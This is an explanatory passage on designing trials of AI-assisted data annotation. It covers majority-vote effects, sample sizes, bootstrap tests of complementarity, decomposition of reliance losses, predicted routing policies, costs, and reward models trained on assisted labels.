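Many teams collect several labels per item and keep the majority choice. Their trials should compare these majority labels, because AI suggestions can make every annotator more accurate and still make the majority labels less accurate.

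If five independent annotators are each right 70% of the time, the probability that at least three are right is

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2+5(0.7)^4(0.3)+(0.7)^5=0.837$$

If all five annotators instead copy a suggestion that is right 75% of the time, each annotator's accuracy rises by five points, but the majority label is right only 75% of the time. When the suggestion is wrong, everyone makes the same mistake, so the vote can't correct it.

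The middle row of the table describes annotators who copy the suggestion on a random half of the items and use their own judgment on the rest.

| How annotators use the suggestion | Each annotator | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| They never see it | 70% | 83.7% |
| They copy it half the time | 72.5% | 78.9% |
| They always copy it | 75% | 75% |

The majority label in the middle row beats both the AI, which is 75% accurate, and a single unaided annotator. A team that made only those comparisons would conclude that its process worked, although five unaided annotators would have given it better labels. Each condition should therefore use as many labels per item as the team would collect in practice. The answers that Xu and colleagues collected showed a milder version of this problem.

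### How many items the trial needs

Comparing two labels for the same item takes far fewer items than comparing groups that labelled different ones. Give an item a score of +1 if only the assisted label is right, −1 if only the unaided label is right, and 0 otherwise. If help corrects a share $b$ of the labels and spoils a share $c$, the average score is $b-c$, which is the gain in accuracy. The variance of one item's score is

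$$b+c-(b-c)^2$$

The last term is tiny when the gain is small, so the standard error of the average over $n$ items is about $\sqrt{(b+c)/n}$. A gain is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the trial to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. Setting $b-c$ equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(b+c)}{(b-c)^2}$$

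If help corrects 6% of labels and spoils 4%, the gain is 2 points and

$$n=\frac{7.84\times 0.10}{0.02^2}=1{,}960$$

Only about 196 of these items, those where one label is right and the other is wrong, affect the result. If each group had different items and unaided accuracy were 75%, the trial would need about 7,150 items per group. The 6% error rate in the references described above would raise the number of items needed for the paired design from 1,960 to about 2,530.

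The estimate of 10% changed labels may be too low if different people provide the assisted and unaided labels, because they will often disagree for reasons unrelated to the AI. If only the assisted label is right on 16% of items and only the unaided label is right on 14%, the gain is still 2 points, but the trial needs 5,880 items. Using majority labels reduces this problem because they vary less from one group of people to another.

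The formula also assumes that the scores are independent, which they are not if one annotator labels many items. With $m$ items per annotator and a correlation of $\rho$ between the scores of two items from the same annotator, the required number grows by a factor of about

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Suppose 20 annotators label 98 items each and $\rho$ is only 0.02. The factor is then 2.94, so the 1,960 items give about as much information as 670 independent ones. Hiring more annotators to label fewer items each is better than giving the same 20 people more items. Agarwal and colleagues had 2,000 participants judge eight statements under each of five designs, and calculated that they could detect a difference of 1.4 points.

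A pilot of a few hundred items can give rough estimates of $b$, $c$ and $\rho$. The team should then set the number of items, the routing threshold and the main comparison before it collects the final data.

### Testing against the better of the two

Complementarity requires assisted annotators to outperform the better of two baselines, the unassisted annotators and the AI alone, but the people running the test don't know for certain which is better. They may choose the weaker baseline if they rely on a small pilot, and if they choose after seeing the final results, they may be tempted to pick the one that the assisted annotators beat.

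The simplest solution is to compare the assisted labels with those of the annotators alone and the AI alone, and count the result as a pass only if both gains are significant. No correction for multiple comparisons is needed. A team that is not complementary fails to beat at least one of the two, so a false pass would require a lucky result in that comparison. Trying several kinds of assistance and reporting the best does require a correction, because each additional kind adds another chance of a lucky pass. Requiring two significant results makes real complementarity harder to detect, especially if the annotators and the AI are about equally accurate.

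Another method is the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary if the researchers had recruited different people. A computer draws a new sample of the same size at random from the trial's annotators, allowing repeats. It recalculates the averages and subtracts the higher of the unaided and AI scores from the assisted score. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of these differences shows how uncertain the gain is. Because the higher score is picked afresh each time, the spread includes the uncertainty about whether the AI is more accurate than unaided annotators. If both are truly 80% accurate and each estimate has a standard error of one point, the higher estimate will average about 80.6%, so this method makes the assisted process slightly more likely to fail the test.

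Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, used the bootstrap in a game about ordering stock. Their 69 participants played in a classroom, with and without a language model's recommendations. Assisted players achieved an average score of 0.5338, compared with 0.4842 for the better of the model and the players without it, a gain of 0.0496. The researchers resampled participants 10,000 times, separately for each version of the game and way of playing, and obtained a one-sided p-value of 0.0001. (The players without the language model still had recommendations from a conventional inventory algorithm, so they were not entirely unaided.)

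A gain in average accuracy doesn't show that any individual did better than both the AI and their own unaided work. Suppose the AI is 80% accurate, half the annotators are 70% accurate alone and the other half are 90% accurate alone. If the weaker annotators copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, average accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. The team passes the test, but the developer could have reached 90% by employing only the stronger annotators.

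Baek and colleagues derive a minimum for the share of people who truly benefit, even if nobody works under both conditions. For each person in the unaided group, take the higher of their score and the AI's. Let $F_a(t)$ be the share of these scores that are at most $t$, and $F_b(t)$ the same share among assisted people. Then

$$P(\text{a person benefits})\geq \max_t\,[F_a(t)-F_b(t)]$$

For example, if 70% of the first set of scores are at most 80 but only 40% of assisted people score that low, at least 30% must have benefited. In the inventory game, the estimated minimum was between 30% and 60%, depending on the version.

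### Finding out why a team fell short

Annotators can lose accuracy by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it on the wrong items. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* shows how to measure these two kinds of loss separately. The method needs each person's own answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer for the same item, so the trial should include a small extra group who answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and again afterwards.

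The invented annotator introduced at the beginning labels 75 of 100 sentences correctly alone and 82 with an AI that scores 85. The annotator and the AI give different answers on 30 sentences. The annotator follows the AI on 19 of these, rightly on 13 and wrongly on 6. The AI's confidence might divide the 30 disagreements as follows.

| AI's confidence | Disagreements | AI right | Annotator right |
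|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| Low | 12 | 4 | 8 |

An ideal decision-maker who knew these odds would follow the AI on the 18 high-confidence sentences and the annotator on the other 12. That gives 24 right answers, plus the 65 on which both were right, for a benchmark $R$ of 89.

The next step is to find the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the annotator did. An ideal decision-maker forced to follow it 19 times would accept one low-confidence answer too many and score about 88.7 on average. Call this $R^m$, and call the annotator's actual score $B$. The shortfall divides into

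$$\underbrace{R-R^m}_{\text{reliance loss}}=0.3,\qquad \underbrace{R^m-B}_{\text{discrimination loss}}=6.7$$

(The paper divides both losses by the ideal decision-maker's lead over the better single party, here $89-85=4$, so that different tasks can be compared.)

This annotator follows the AI almost exactly as often as they should, but on the wrong sentences. Advising them to trust the AI less would therefore prevent less than one labelling error. Showing the AI's confidence more clearly, or explaining which kinds of sentence it gets wrong, could prevent several.

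The paper's reanalysis of Bansal and colleagues' law school questions gives a similar result. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, even the ideal decision-maker scored only slightly higher than the AI alone, so no change to the interface could have helped a team beat the AI by much. A labelling team can make this calculation from a pilot, before it builds an assistant.

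The benchmark is easy to overestimate. If every sentence counts as a separate situation, the ideal decision-maker appears to know each answer in advance and scores 95 in the example. The paper's remedy is to group similar items, work out the best choice for each group on part of the data, and measure the benchmark on the rest.

### Predicting designs that nobody has tried

A team could show labellers the AI's answer on every item, only on uncertain ones, or in a simplified form, but it can't run a trial of every version. Agarwal and colleagues found a way to predict the results of many designs from a single experiment. They measure $V(x)$, the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the AI's estimate $x$ of the probability that it is true. The AI's estimates must be calibrated, so that the AI alone is right with probability $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger.

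They estimated $V$ from 1,501 people who judged 30 statements each. At $x=0.5$, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI could only guess. When the AI was confident, they did worse than if they had simply accepted its answer. The best policy gives each statement to whoever is more likely to be right, so its accuracy is the average over all statements of

$$\max\{V(x),\,x,\,1-x\}$$

For GPT-4o, this meant using people's answers when $x$ was between 0.33 and 0.69, and the AI's answers otherwise. The researchers predicted the accuracy of this and several other policies, then tested them on new participants.

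| Design | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything unaided | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People judge everything and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People judge everything and see one of three AI ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI judges confident cases, unaided people judge the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI judges confident cases, people see its estimate on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |

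No prediction was off by more than 1.6 points, and the method correctly predicted that automating the confident cases would help more than any way of displaying the AI's estimates.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This was not quite true, because the statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for people, which probably explains why unaided people did better than predicted. The assumption is less plausible for an assistant that shows quotations or arguments, because two explanations with the same probability can persuade people to different degrees. The participants also learned the right answer after each statement, so a labelling team would need to measure $V$ on its own annotators, and again once they have had practice.

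If $V$ stays the same, the team can estimate the effect of a new model without another human trial. For GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, Agarwal and colleagues predict 86.4% accuracy for the AI alone and 86.7% for the best combination. In that combination, people would still judge 13.9% of the statements but add only 0.3 percentage points to accuracy. If they judged every statement with the AI's estimate in view, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

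### Counting the cost

Time savings should be measured, not assumed, because they vary widely between tasks. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), 18 people divided videos into labelled segments, and for most of them, starting from a model's draft cut the time by a median of 35%. Schroeder and colleagues, however, found that AI suggestions made annotators slower.

The fairest trial compares the final labels that each method can produce on the same budget, including the cost of running the AI and checking its output. The money for five unaided labels would buy nearly eight assisted ones at the speeds in the video experiment, but only three or four at the speeds in the New York conversations. Extra assisted labels are less useful than they seem if annotators tend to copy the same AI suggestion.

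In the MIT fact-checking experiment, when people judged the uncertain statements unaided, they spent 16 seconds per statement, averaged over the whole set. With the AI's estimates they spent 20 seconds, partly because that design sent them more statements. Even if the 0.2-point gain was real, each extra correct label took more than half an hour of additional human work.

### Testing the models trained on the labels

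Better labels are useful only if they lead to better models or better evaluations. To test this for training data, the team can train one model on each set of labels, using the same items, starting model and settings. It should repeat each training run several times, because random variation in training also affects the results. It can then compare the models on test items whose reference labels were produced without the assistant.

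Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They had the same annotators check preference data in three ways and trained a reward model after each. The starting model averaged 71.0 points across a set of benchmarks.

| What annotators could use | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus guidance that language models had written for each comparison | 72.1 | 1.1 |
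| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

In a related experiment, data that language models had checked without human guidance improved the score by only 0.1. Assisted annotation therefore seems to have produced better training data than either people or models alone, which is how complementarity would show up in a trained model.

The three methods used different subsets of the data. Models trained on these subsets before annotators had checked the data already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.7-point benefit of the written guidance could be mostly luck. The full protocol's lead is too large to explain this way, but the protocol combined web search, running code and advice from language models, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The annotators' labels also served as examples for language models that labelled more data, so the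 gains come from the whole process, not just the human labels. The estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison isn't broken down by method, so it is unclear whether more unaided labels for the same money would have closed the gap.

The benchmarks are mostly independent of the annotators, but not always of the AI. Some have answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Others rely on model judgments, including one whose preference labels began as GPT-4 ratings that people then verified. If annotators consulted a related model, their labels could train the reward model towards the same preferences, which would raise its score on that benchmark even if it had not become better at judging responses. A team should therefore report separate scores for benchmarks based on checkable answers, unaided human preferences and model ratings.

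Liu and colleagues also tested how often each method's labels matched their gold set. On objective comparisons, people without language models matched 81% of the gold labels and language models alone matched 75%. Language models guided by human labels matched 87%, or 93% when they saw the most similar human-labelled examples. These figures are weaker evidence than the reward-model scores because the annotators who made the gold set had used language models themselves.
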